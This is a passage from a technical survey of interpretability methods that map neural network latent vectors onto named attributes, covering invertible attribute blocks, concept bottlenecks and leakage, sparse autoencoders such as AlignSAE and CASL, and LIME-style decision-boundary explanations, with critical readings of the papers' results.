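Esser and colleagues assume that, over the whole dataset, the blocks are independent and follow a standard Gaussian. This lets a user sample a block, or interpolate linearly between two of its values, without leaving the range of typical values. For a pair of images *a* and *b* that share attribute *F*, they also require the two *F* blocks to have correlation *σ<sub>ab</sub>* and all other blocks to be uncorrelated between the images. They set *σ<sub>ab</sub>* to 0.9 in every experiment. A value of 1 would force the two *F* blocks to be identical, which is too strict when some pairs match badly.

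Training adjusts *T* to make the latent vectors of the pairs as probable as possible under these assumptions. Leaving out constants, the loss for one pair is

½‖*z̃<sup>a</sup>*‖² + ½ Σ<sub>*k*≠*F*</sub> ‖*z̃<sub>k</sub><sup>b</sup>*‖² + ‖*z̃<sub>F</sub><sup>b</sup>* − *σ<sub>ab</sub>* *z̃<sub>F</sub><sup>a</sup>*‖² / (2(1 − *σ<sub>ab</sub>*²)) − log|det *T*′(*z<sup>a</sup>*)| − log|det *T*′(*z<sup>b</sup>*)|.

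The terms ½‖*z̃<sup>a</sup>*‖² and ½‖*z̃<sub>k</sub><sup>b</sup>*‖² penalise values far from zero, which are rare under a standard Gaussian. They cover every block of image *a* and every block of image *b* except *F*.

The fraction compares the two *F* blocks. Suppose the block has a single entry, equal to 1 for image *a*. If the entry for image *b* is 0.9, the fraction is zero, and if it is −1, the fraction is 1.9²/0.38 = 9.5. In any other block, an entry of −1 for image *b* adds only 0.5, whatever the entry for image *a*. Similarity between the images therefore lowers the loss only in block *F*, so training moves whatever the two images have in common into that block.

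The logarithms contain the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much *T* stretches or shrinks a small volume around a latent vector. Without them, *T* could make every other term tiny by mapping all images to nearly zero. Shrinking makes the determinant small and its negative logarithm large, which cancels the gain. For a general network with 2,048 inputs, this determinant would be slow to compute, but in a coupling layer its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

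The same scheme works for pairs that differ only in one attribute. The correlation then applies to every block except the one for that attribute.

### How many dimensions each attribute gets

The blocks have to share a fixed number of entries, so Esser and colleagues estimate in advance how many each attribute needs. They take pairs that share attribute *F* and calculate, for each coordinate of the original latent vector, the correlation between its values for the two images. If the network ignores the attribute, sharing it should not make the vectors more alike, and the correlations will be near zero. They combine the correlations into a score *s<sub>F</sub>*, give the residual the highest possible score, and set the block's size to

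*N<sub>F</sub>* = *N* exp(*s<sub>F</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*), rounded down,

where *N* is the length of the latent vector. They tried this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours, with an autoencoder and a digit classifier whose latent vectors both have 64 entries.

| Network | Digit block | Colour block | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
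| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The autoencoder has to reproduce the colours, while the classifier can discard them, so the difference between the rows makes sense. The absolute sizes are harder to interpret, because the printed formula sums the correlations over all coordinates, but the sizes in the table only fit if the score is their average. If the scores were sums, digit and colour would each need an average correlation above 0.98 in the same network. That is impossible for two independent attributes, because each correlation is the share of a coordinate's variance that the attribute explains, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. If the scores are averages, the autoencoder scores roughly 0.5 for colour and nearly zero for digit, while the classifier scores nearly zero for colour and 0.7 for digit. An attribute with a score of zero would still get 11 or 12 of the 64 entries,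 so the classifier's 11 colour entries are not evidence that it retains any colour.

### Defining an attribute with two sketches

Suitable image pairs can be hard to find, and labelling thousands of pictures to create them is expensive. Esser and colleagues therefore let a user define an attribute with two drawings. For roundness, the user draws one sketch with mostly round curves and another with mostly angular lines. A style transfer algorithm, which redraws one picture in the manner of another, then produces a round version and an angular version of every training image. The original and its two versions form three pairs that differ in roundness but should otherwise have the same content.

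Style transfer changes contours, texture and colour, so the approach suits attributes such as roundness but offers no obvious way to put glasses on a face or make it older. The two sketches may also differ in ways the user didn't intend, such as how dark or dense their lines are, and the block will learn those differences too. The annotator for "Male" that learned hair length had a similar problem, but here two drawings determine the whole training set.

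### Testing a classifier one block at a time

Esser and colleagues first checked the blocks by swapping them between images in autoencoders. When they combined the species block of one animal photograph with the residual of another, the decoded image showed an animal of the first picture's species looking in the same direction as the animal in the second. With fashion photographs, they transferred one person's appearance to another while keeping the second person's pose. These examples suggest that the blocks separate attributes that vary freely in the data, but the researchers chose which pictures to show.

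For classifiers, they varied one block by a random walk, held the others fixed, and recorded the output after each step. The walk keeps pulling the block back towards typical values, so it doesn't drift to extremes. In the ColorMNIST classifier, which was about 97% accurate, changes to the digit block often altered the predicted class, while changes to the colour block barely affected the output. The low correlation for colour already suggested this result. If the layer contains almost no colour information, the "colour" block has little colour to vary, and the walk mainly confirms that the block contains no information about the digit.

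They also tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained to recognise animals from their faces. Its latent vector has 2,048 entries, which *T* divided into blocks for greyness, roundness and a residual. Changing the greyness block had little effect, but changing the roundness block often changed the predicted animal. Esser and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies partly on the shape of contours. They plot the responses but give no measure of sensitivity for comparing classifiers.

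### Beards and gender

In their best-known failure, on CelebA, moving a latent vector towards "more beard" also changed the gender of three of the four faces they show. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs.

This experiment had no attribute blocks, so they did not cause the entanglement. Esser and colleagues had trained *T* without pairs, only to make its output follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They then moved along the mean difference between the transformed vectors of faces with and without beards, which includes differences in gender as well. Although the nonlinear map didn't prevent this entanglement, it did improve the intermediate images. Straight lines in the transformed space decoded to plausible pictures, while straight lines in the autoencoder's original space produced images that looked like double exposures.

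In a follow-up, *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) trained blocks for six CelebA attributes (hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smiling), using pairs with matching labels. Replacing the beard block no longer changed a face's gender, but in their examples it had no effect on women's faces. They suggest that the network had learned the correct causal structure, in which gender influences beards and not the reverse.

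The requirement that blocks be independent could also explain this. Nearly all bearded faces in CelebA are men's, so two independent blocks cannot record "has a beard" and "is male". The beard block can instead record how much beard a face would have if it were a man's, and changing it would then not alter a woman's face. An equally independent solution would record beards directly and let the gender block affect only beardless faces. Both solutions fit the training objective, so finding one is weak evidence about causes. An auditor could use the first kind of beard block to test how a classifier treats bearded men, but not how it would treat a bearded woman.

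### Recovering what a network ignores

A classifier's latent vector, *z*, lacks the information that earlier layers have discarded. Rearranging *z* into blocks cannot recover this information, so it cannot show a user what the network ignores. Rombach and colleagues obtain the missing information from a separate autoencoder, whose latent vector, *z̄*, contains enough detail to reconstruct the image.

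They then train an invertible network *t* that takes *z̄* as its input and *z* as additional information, and outputs a vector

*v* = *t*(*z̄* | *z*).

The loss pushes *v* towards a standard Gaussian distribution that does not depend on *z*, so *v* should contain only what *z* leaves out, which Rombach and colleagues call the network's invariances. To see them, a user keeps *z* fixed, draws several random values of *v*, inverts *t* and decodes the results. The features that vary between the images are those the network discards at that layer, and the rest are those it has kept. A second invertible network, trained on pairs as before, divides *z̄* into attribute blocks so that the user can also describe the differences in words.

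Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network that places pictures of the same person close together. In deeper layers, the sampled faces varied more in pose, as they should if the network identifies people from any angle. But glasses remained visible at every layer, which means that FaceNet encodes them as part of a person's identity. When the researchers replaced one attribute block at a time, replacing the gender or glasses block changed FaceNet's output most. They infer that the network may fail to recognise someone who has just put on glasses. The result for gender is harder to interpret, because replacing that block also changed hair length.

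They also followed a small classifier, SqueezeNet, while it learned to recognise ColorMNIST digits. After 4,000 training steps, its latent vector explained 2.57% of the variance in the digit block and 38.44% of the variance in the block for background colour. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 36.08% and 2.76%. By then, the classifier was discarding most of the colour information before its final layer. It could still recognise most digits with only 36.08% of the digit block's variance explained, because the block varies continuously while a digit has only ten possible values, so some of the variance has nothing to do with which digit the image shows.

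Another experiment compared two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and one on versions with altered textures. Samples generated from the ordinary classifier's latent vector for a patch of pure texture showed recognisable objects of the matching class. When stylisation removed an object's texture, the samples no longer resembled the object. The other classifier showed the opposite pattern. These results agree with earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and the user can see from the samples what the network retained without needing a list of attributes.

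The drawback is that flaws in the autoencoder's images can again affect the results. The first method feeds an edited vector straight into the rest of the classifier, but Rombach and colleagues decode an image and run the whole network on it.

### Later invertible maps

Most of the later work uses invertible maps to edit images. In *StyleFlow* (2020) and *Flow Plugin Network for conditional generation* (2021), the map takes attributes as an extra input and converts random noise into a latent vector with those attributes. *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) also uses a list of attributes as input, and it reuses an existing autoencoder. To edit a photograph this way, a user must first know its current attributes, which usually requires another classifier.

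*PluGeN* (Wołczyk, Proszewska and colleagues, 2021) stays closer to the block design. It leaves a trained image generator unchanged and learns an invertible map that gives each labelled attribute one coordinate, with values around −1 when the attribute is absent and +1 when it is present. The remaining coordinates form the residual. The method needs a label for each image instead of pairs, and intermediate values produce a slight smile or a thin beard even though the labels are binary.

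On CelebA, Wołczyk and colleagues edited two attributes at a time and used a separate classifier to check whether both matched the request. For women with beards, PluGeN succeeded in 59% of cases, compared with 33% for a method that trains its own VAE to separate the attributes and 31% for a map that takes attributes as an extra input. Over all 20 combinations, the three methods were almost level, at 69%, 70% and 67% respectively. For bald women, another rare combination, PluGeN succeeded in only 19% of cases, compared with 39% for the map with attributes as an input. The classifier may use beards to recognise men, as Wołczyk and colleagues point out for a related test, and would then count some successful edits as failures.

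PluGeN can put beards on women, probably because of its assumption about independence. Esser and colleagues require the blocks to be independent over the whole dataset. Wołczyk and colleagues require independence only among images with the same labels, so the beard and gender coordinates can remain correlated overall, and the beard coordinate can represent a beard regardless of gender.

Recent papers have extended this idea. *LeapFactual* (2025) learns a continuous flow that separates the information a classifier uses, such as which digit an image shows, from the rest, such as handwriting style. It then uses the flow to construct examples that would change the classifier's decision. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) applies ten coupling blocks to the latent vectors of a text autoencoder to separate elements of meaning.

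Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give invertible maps a smaller role. Their encoder turns a network's latent vector into one vector per attribute, whose length indicates whether the attribute is present and whose direction indicates how it appears. The encoder has no inverse, so they cannot map an edited attribute vector back into the original network, and they train a new output layer to imitate that network. They use invertible maps only to generate attribute vectors with the opposite label, and say another kind of model could do this. The effects they measure are therefore those of the new output layer, and apply to the original network only as far as the imitation is accurate.

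### When the map is too flexible

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious doubt about flexible invertible maps. It examines attempts to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher maps a latent vector into blocks, replaces one block with the corresponding block from another input, and maps the result back. If the network's output changes as it would under the algorithm, the researcher concludes that the block represents one of the algorithm's variables.

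Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an invertible map can make any network that solves a task appear to follow any algorithm for that task. They also found such maps in practice, using the task of completing a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a nonlinear map, untrained, randomly initialised language models matched the algorithm's predictions on 100% of the test swaps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

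The network of Esser and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because they train it on image pairs and never on the classifier's outputs, so it has no opportunity to learn edits that produce a desired response. But a map with up to 12 rounds of coupling can still compute an attribute from raw information that the classifier merely passes along. A clean digit block might then reflect *T*'s ability to recognise digits more than anything the classifier computes. The SqueezeNet experiment provides some reassurance, since a similarly flexible map found little trace of the digit early in training. A user can check directly by also training *T* on an untrained copy of the classifier. If the digit block separates the digits just as well there, the classifier's training didn't produce that separation.

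## Reserving latent dimensions for named attributes

An invertible network rearranges an already trained latent space. The designer can also reserve a coordinate for an attribute such as "Smiling" during training, and adjust the encoder until that coordinate follows the attribute. A user can then read or edit the attribute through that one number. This method requires labels, because unlabelled images don't determine which coordinates a network should use.

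### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Suppose two numbers describe every photograph: how much the person smiles, *s*, and how bright the picture is, *d*. They vary independently, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. A VAE could store them in separate coordinates, but it could equally well store

*u* = (*s* + *d*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *d*)/√2.

These are also independent and standard Gaussian. A decoder that first recovers *s* and *d* from them produces the same images with the same probabilities. But raising *u* by 1 raises both the smile and the brightness by 0.71. Unlabelled photographs fit both versions equally well, however many the VAE is trained on.

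*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that this problem is general. For any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the overall distribution unchanged. Separating the factors without labels therefore depends on biases built into the network or on structure in the data. Such biases exist, and VAEs sometimes separate factors on their own. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, they found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to tell without labels which runs had succeeded.

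A small number of labels can solve much of that problem. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2020), Locatello and colleagues found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to select good models from a large set trained without supervision. Using the labels during training helped further, and the labels could be somewhat imprecise. The datasets were mostly artificial images in which every factor varied independently. In CelebA, however, beards are correlated with gender, so a small labelled sample may contain no bearded women, and the labels then provide little information about how to separate the two attributes.

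### Putting images in order along one coordinate

The attribute-regularised VAE, which Ashis Pati and Alexander Lerch introduced in 2020 for music and images, reserves one coordinate for each attribute. It adds a term to the VAE's usual loss that compares images in pairs. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the attribute's value for image *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is that image's value on the reserved coordinate, the term for a pair is

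| tanh(*δ*(*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>*)) − sgn(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>j</sub>*) |,

averaged over all pairs in a training batch. The function sgn returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The function tanh is a smooth version of it, which training needs because sgn has no useful gradient. The user sets *δ*, which controls how quickly tanh approaches 1 or −1.

Two handwritten digits with stroke thicknesses of 3 and 5 have an attribute difference of −2, so sgn gives −1. With *δ* = 1, if the encoder places the thin digit at 0.4 and the thick one at 0.1, the order is wrong and the term equals |0.29 + 1| = 1.29. Swapping the positions lowers it to 0.71, and moving the digits two units apart in the right order lowers it to 0.04. With *δ* = 10, a gap of only 0.3 in the right order lowers the term to 0.005, so a large *δ* makes the term depend almost entirely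 on the order.

The size of the attribute difference does not affect the loss, which would be the same for thicknesses of 3 and 50. The coordinate therefore ranks images by the attribute without measuring it, and equal steps along the coordinate need not produce equal changes in thickness.

Yes-or-no labels such as CelebA's fit this loss less well. Two faces labelled as smiling have an attribute difference of zero, so the loss is smallest when they have the same position, even if one is grinning and the other smiling faintly. This pulls smiling and unsmiling faces into two clumps, while another part of the VAE's loss pulls the coordinate towards a bell curve. Labels that grade how much each face is smiling would avoid this conflict.

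The pairwise term also does nothing to remove the attribute from other coordinates. The reserved coordinate can order faces perfectly by smiling even if two others also carry information about smiling. The term does not keep correlated attributes out of the reserved coordinate either, so a coordinate that ranks faces by beard will also rank most men above most women.

### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

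An attribute-regularised VAE keeps its remaining coordinates as a residual. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues removed the residual altogether in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their networks first predict a list of attributes from an image, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the class from those scores alone:

input *x* → attribute scores *a* → class *y*.

If the last step is a weighted sum, its weights explain how the scores determine the class, so no surrogate model is necessary. A user who notices a wrong score for wing colour can correct it and see how the prediction changes. However, developers have to build the classifier this way from the start and label every attribute it might need. Replacing an existing classifier with a bottleneck doesn't explain how the original worked.

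Even without a residual, unnamed information can still reach the class through the scores, which is called leakage. Suppose the task is to recognise smiling women, but "Smile" is the only attribute on the list. During training the network might learn to output these scores:

| Face | "Smile" score |
|---|---|
| Smiling woman | 0.95 |
| Smiling man | 0.80 |
| Anyone not smiling | 0.10 |

The "Smile" score agrees with the label for every face at a cutoff of 0.5, but the last layer picks out the smiling women perfectly with a cutoff of 0.9. Gender therefore decides the outcome for everyone who smiles, while an auditor would conclude that the decision depends only on smiling.

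Training both steps together encourages leakage, because any information in the scores that helps predict the class lowers the training loss. Training the attribute predictor first and freezing it reduces this pressure but doesn't prevent leakage, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). A predictor may be more confident about women's smiles, for instance because lipstick makes them easier to see, and the last layer can use that difference.

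Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would close this channel in the example, but the classifier could then no longer tell smiling women from smiling men. Adding an unnamed residual would let the classifier get gender information from there and keep the "Smile" score free of it. The user would then have to find out how much of the decision depends on the residual.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders keep a residual and leave the original network as it is. They take a latent vector *z* and rewrite it as a much longer list *c*, called a code, in which only a few entries are active at a time:

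*c* = ReLU(*Wz* + *b*), *ẑ* = *Dc* + *b*′.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² and either adds a penalty on the total activity in the code or allows only a fixed number of active entries. Each entry, or unit, has its own column in *D*, which is a direction in the original latent space. The code is made longer because networks seem to represent more features than they have coordinates, so each coordinate helps represent several.

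In the usual version, people or language models name the units afterwards. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) had GPT-4o describe each unit from the images that activated it most. They then compared the units with existing labels in six image datasets, including CelebA. On average, the units predicted the labels better than captions from image-description models did.

Locatello's objection applies here too, since the training doesn't use the user's list of attributes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe several ways in which units and concepts fail to correspond. One concept may split across several units, specialised units may fill gaps in a general one, or concepts that often occur together may merge into one unit. Recent methods therefore use the labels in training. Papers on these methods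 call the result "aligned", but *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses that word for units that respond to the same thing in different networks, whether or not that thing has a name.

### AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) divide the code into one slot per named concept and a large set of free features that serve as the residual. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after training the model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The code had 10,000 free features and six slots, one for each kind of fact a question could be about: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

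The autoencoder first trains in the ordinary way, without labels. A second stage then adds three terms to the loss:

- The alignment loss converts the six slot activities into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct slot. If that slot has activity 3 and the other five have 0, its probability is *e*³/(*e*³ + 5) = 0.80 and the loss is −log 0.80 = 0.22.
- The decorrelation loss penalises squared correlations between slots and free features, so that the residual doesn't duplicate the named concepts.
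- The value loss trains a small extra network to predict the answer itself, such as "Wesleyan University", from the slots alone.

The value loss encourages something very like leakage in a bottleneck. Six numbers can identify a particular university only if their strengths encode which university it is. To the extent that the value loss succeeds, the activity of the "university" slot therefore encodes more than whether the question asks about a university.

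Yang and colleagues first checked whether the most active slot matched the question. In the sixth layer, it matched for all questions worded as in training and for 91.2% of questions with new wording. They then tested whether they could control the model's answer by adding another slot's direction to the latent vector. For example, when they asked for a person's birth date and added the "university" direction with strength 2, the model named the person's university instead. Such swaps succeeded 84.7% of the time according to the results tables, although the abstract gives 94.8%. At strength 10, the success rate fell to 23%. Many failed swaps still produced an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university.

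Removing one loss at a time shows how much the ability to read an attribute from its reserved dimensions can differ from the ability to control it through them. The table gives swap success at the best strength for each version.

| Second-stage training | Correct slot, new wording | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| Without alignment | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
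| Without decorrelation | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| Without value | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

Guessing would find the correct slot 16.7% of the time. Without the decorrelation loss, the slots still identified most questions, but adding their directions rarely produced the intended answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to concept information ending up in the free features. They also call this leakage, though it runs in the opposite direction from leakage in a bottleneck. Without the value loss, the slots identified questions no better than chance, but very large steps along their directions changed most answers as intended.

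Another experiment used questions that combine two of 20 relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?". A linear annotator recognised the relation almost perfectly, but moving along its weights produced fewer successful swaps than using AlignSAE's slots. Pahde and colleagues likewise found that the weights that best predict a concept can be poor directions for changing it.

Yang and colleagues caution that the match between slots and concepts comes from the added training and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the information. The swaps are better evidence about GPT-2, because they act on the original network and change its answers. So far the evidence comes mainly from a small model, invented facts and questions built from templates.

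### Fixing the code from the labels

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) let the labels determine which parts of the code are active and leave out the free features. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts, such as "blond hair", "holding a gun" and "on a boat". Each concept has a block of ten entries in the code, which are zero if the prompt lacks the concept and otherwise take learned values that are the same for every prompt. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reproduce each prompt's embedding, its numerical version.

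Because a concept's ten values never vary, the decoder always turns them into the same vector *v<sub>k</sub>*. The reconstruction of a prompt with the set of concepts *S* is therefore just

*x̂* = Σ<sub>*k* in *S*</sub> *v<sub>k</sub>*,

and training amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on the yes-or-no labels. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks could separate the concepts more finely, but a block of any size still produces a single vector per concept. Larger blocks might make training easier, but they wouldn't let the decoder represent anything new.

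This regression predicts the latent vector from the labels, the reverse of what an annotator does. Each *v<sub>k</sub>* estimates how the embedding changes when one concept is added and the other listed concepts stay the same. This helps with correlated attributes. In the earlier latent space with *z*<sub>1</sub> = attribute + lighting and *z*<sub>2</sub> = lighting, regressing *z* on both quantities gives the correct direction for the attribute, (1, 0), even if the two are correlated, whereas the difference between group means would include some of the lighting. This works only if the lighting has a label and the two don't always occur together.

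The researchers tested this with combinations missing from the training prompts. In some settings, for instance, no training prompt had a character with both blond hair and blue eyes. They took prompts for brown-haired, blue-eyed characters, removed the "brown hair" vector and added the "blond hair" one. The hair changed colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. They say this may be an easy case and that edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture. They made no numerical comparison with other editing methods.

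The method gives directions for changing a latent vector, but it can't yet identify the attributes of a new input because the researchers didn't train an encoder. The encoder they propose would multiply its output by a mask of zeros and ones marking which concepts are present, so someone would still have to label each new input first.

### CASL and the attribute "smiling"

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, work with faces. They train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the narrowest layer of an image-generating diffusion model. The code has 65,536 units. They then freeze the autoencoder and learn a separate linear map for each attribute, which turns the code into a shift of the latent vector:

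Δ*z* = *Mc* + *m*.

Training adjusts *M* and *m* for "smiling" until the edited picture moves from the description "face" towards "smiling face", as measured by CLIP, and penalises changes to the pixels. The supervision therefore comes from short texts, not CelebA's labels. The units with the largest weights in *M* are treated as the units for smiling.

To measure how much information these units contain about each attribute, He and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the top-ranked units. They used equal numbers of faces with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 0.5.

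| Attribute | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.671 | 0.851 | 0.993 |
| Blond hair | 0.677 | 0.843 | 0.938 |
| No beard | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Young | 0.655 | 0.757 | 0.855 |
| Big nose | 0.675 | 0.736 | 0.818 |

The best single unit for smiling is wrong about a third of the time, so the attribute is spread over several units. According to the text, all five attributes exceed 0.93 with 16 units, but the table supports this only for smiling and blond hair. The 0.993 for smiling is surprisingly high, since a full image classifier that the same researchers trained on CelebA reached 0.934 for smiling on ordinary test photographs. This suggests that the faces in the unit test were easier.

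The second test edits pictures. For each edit, the editing precision ratio compares the intended change with the side effects:

ratio = average change in the target attribute's score / average change in the other attributes' scores.

A separate attribute classifier trained on CelebA produces the scores, and the ratio uses the absolute size of each change. If an edit changes the "Smiling" score by 4 and the other 39 scores by 1 on average, the ratio is 4. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how strong an edit is, or whether it adds or removes a smile. Changes in the other scores also lower the ratio, even though a real smile usually opens the mouth and lifts the cheeks, and CelebA has attributes for both.

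CASL, using only the top unit, achieved a ratio of 4.465 for smiling on 32 test photographs. The next best method, SwiftEdit, which edits pictures from text instructions, achieved 3.359. These scores came from the classifier ResNet18, and He and colleagues repeat the comparison with three other classifiers in their supplementary material.

| Attribute classifier | CASL | SwiftEdit |
|---|---|---|
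| ResNet18 | 4.465 | 3.359 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.237 | 4.516 |
| VGG16 | 3.628 | 4.684 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.371 | 2.426 |

SwiftEdit leads with all three, though barely with the last. He and colleagues advise using the ratio only to compare methods under the same classifier. But these figures show that the choice of classifier can also decide which method wins, so CASL's lead for smiling is weak evidence. For "Big Nose", CASL's ratio with ResNet18 was the highest of any method tested but still only 1.060, meaning that the edit changed the nose score hardly more than it changed the average of the other scores.

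A successful edit with CASL is weak evidence of what the selected unit represents. AlignSAE adds the unit's own decoder direction, but CASL adds the unit's column of *M*, which is trained specifically to produce smiles. The unit only determines how strongly to apply that shift in each part of the picture, so in principle the edit could work with a unit that is active on most faces and has nothing to do with smiling.

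The best number of units also differs for reading and editing. Reading accuracy rose steadily from one unit to 16, whereas the editing ratio was best with one unit and fell as the researchers added more.

### Testing units on pairs that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues test how well the units of ordinary sparse autoencoders, trained without attribute labels, correspond to human labels. The labels cover 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained four types of autoencoder on latent vectors from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionary sizes (the length of the code) from 128 to 4,096 units.

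To match units to an attribute, the method treats each unit as on or off and predicts that the attribute is present if any unit in a group of up to three is on. Suppose images 1 to 4 out of ten show a striped belly. Unit A is on for images 1 and 2, and unit B is on for images 3, 4 and 5. Unit A detects half the striped bellies with no false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1. Unit B alone scores 0.57. Together, the two units detect all four cases with one false alarm and score 0.89.

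The procedure builds such groups one unit at a time. It first picks the unit that best fits the labels, with extra weight on avoiding false positives. It then adds units to cover the cases still missing, stopping when the F1 score no longer improves. Groups matched the labels better than single units did. Because a larger dictionary makes chance matches more likely, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

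They then test whether a matched group responds when only its attribute changes. An image generator edited bird photographs to replace one attribute with another, such as a solid breast with a spotted one, and removed one kind of object from everyday scenes. A classifier and people checked the edits, leaving 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. In the breast example, a pair scores 1 point if the "spotted" group switches on and another if the "solid" group switches off, and loses a point for each response in the wrong direction. Scenes are scored only on the removal, so the maximum average is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes. Untrained autoencoders scored near zero.

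Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to edited pictures. The clearest case was TopK, a design that allows a fixed number of active units per image, on CLIP's vectors for birds. Its match with the labels improved up to 2,048 units, but its response peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. In everyday scenes, three of the four designs also responded worse at the largest sizes. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, instead kept improving on scenes up to 2,048 units. The decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Across all the autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors, match and response were positively correlated for birds, but for scenes the correlation was close to zero for groups of units and negative for single units.

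A unit that matched the label "sports ball" suggests why. The four pictures that activated it most all showed tennis, but one contained no visible ball. Tennis scenes and balls appear together so often in ordinary photographs that a tennis unit fits the label well. Such a unit may stay active when the ball is removed, because the court and players remain. Subtracting the untrained score doesn't correct for this, because the correlation between tennis and balls isn't due to chance. A larger dictionary can hold more specialised units of this kind, which would explain why its matches improve while its responses get worse.

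A high match is therefore evidence that a unit correlates with an attribute in a particular collection of pictures, but it doesn't show how the unit would respond if only that attribute changed. The same limit applies to CASL's accuracy of 0.993 for smiling. Testing those 16 units on pairs of faces that differ only in the smile would separate units for smiling from units for raised cheeks or posed photographs.

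Edited pairs also have weaknesses. In a blind recheck, people rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that the classifier had not flagged, so some of the remaining pairs probably contain unintended changes. Groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. An explanation that lists many attributes would therefore contain quite a few false changes, although Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low.

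They also compared the sparse units with a linear annotator trained on the original latent vectors. On CLIP's vectors for birds, all four types of autoencoder matched the labels far less well than the annotator did. A user who already has labels for an attribute may therefore lose accuracy by using sparse units learned without those labels.

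## Finding which attributes would carry an input across the decision boundary

A linear annotator can score an attribute from a latent vector, but the score doesn't show whether the attribute mattered to a particular decision. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore look for a small change that would make the classifier switch classes, and describe it in the user's attributes. For a photograph classified as a smiling woman, the change might be mostly "less smile", with a little "more blur". Their method is called DBA-ATT (decision boundary approximation with attributes). Like the older method LIME, it fits a simple surrogate to the classifier's outputs on artificial variants of the input. The two methods differ mainly in where they get those variants.

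### Why sampling around the input can mislead

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain a photograph, LIME cuts it into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on each copy and fits a weighted sum *g* to the resulting class probabilities *f* by minimising

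Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²).

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ lists the patches that remain in *z*, and *D* is the distance of *z* from the original photograph *x*. The width *σ* controls how local the fit is. A copy at distance *σ* gets a weight of 0.37, and one at 2*σ* gets 0.02. The patches with the largest coefficients in *g* form the explanation.

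Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that image patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone covers the whole image. Blur poses the same problem. Using attribute scores instead of patches would solve this, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues built such a variant, LIME-ATT, for comparison. Sampling around the input remains common. For example, *ConceptSMILE* (2026) weights altered images by their closeness to the original and fits a separate surrogate for each concept.

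But if the input lies far from the decision boundary, nearly all the close variants get the same class, and the surrogate describes only small changes in probability. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that these changes matter little to the people affected. Someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would like to know what would have changed the bank's decision. Also, classifiers trained for accuracy often produce unreliable probabilities.

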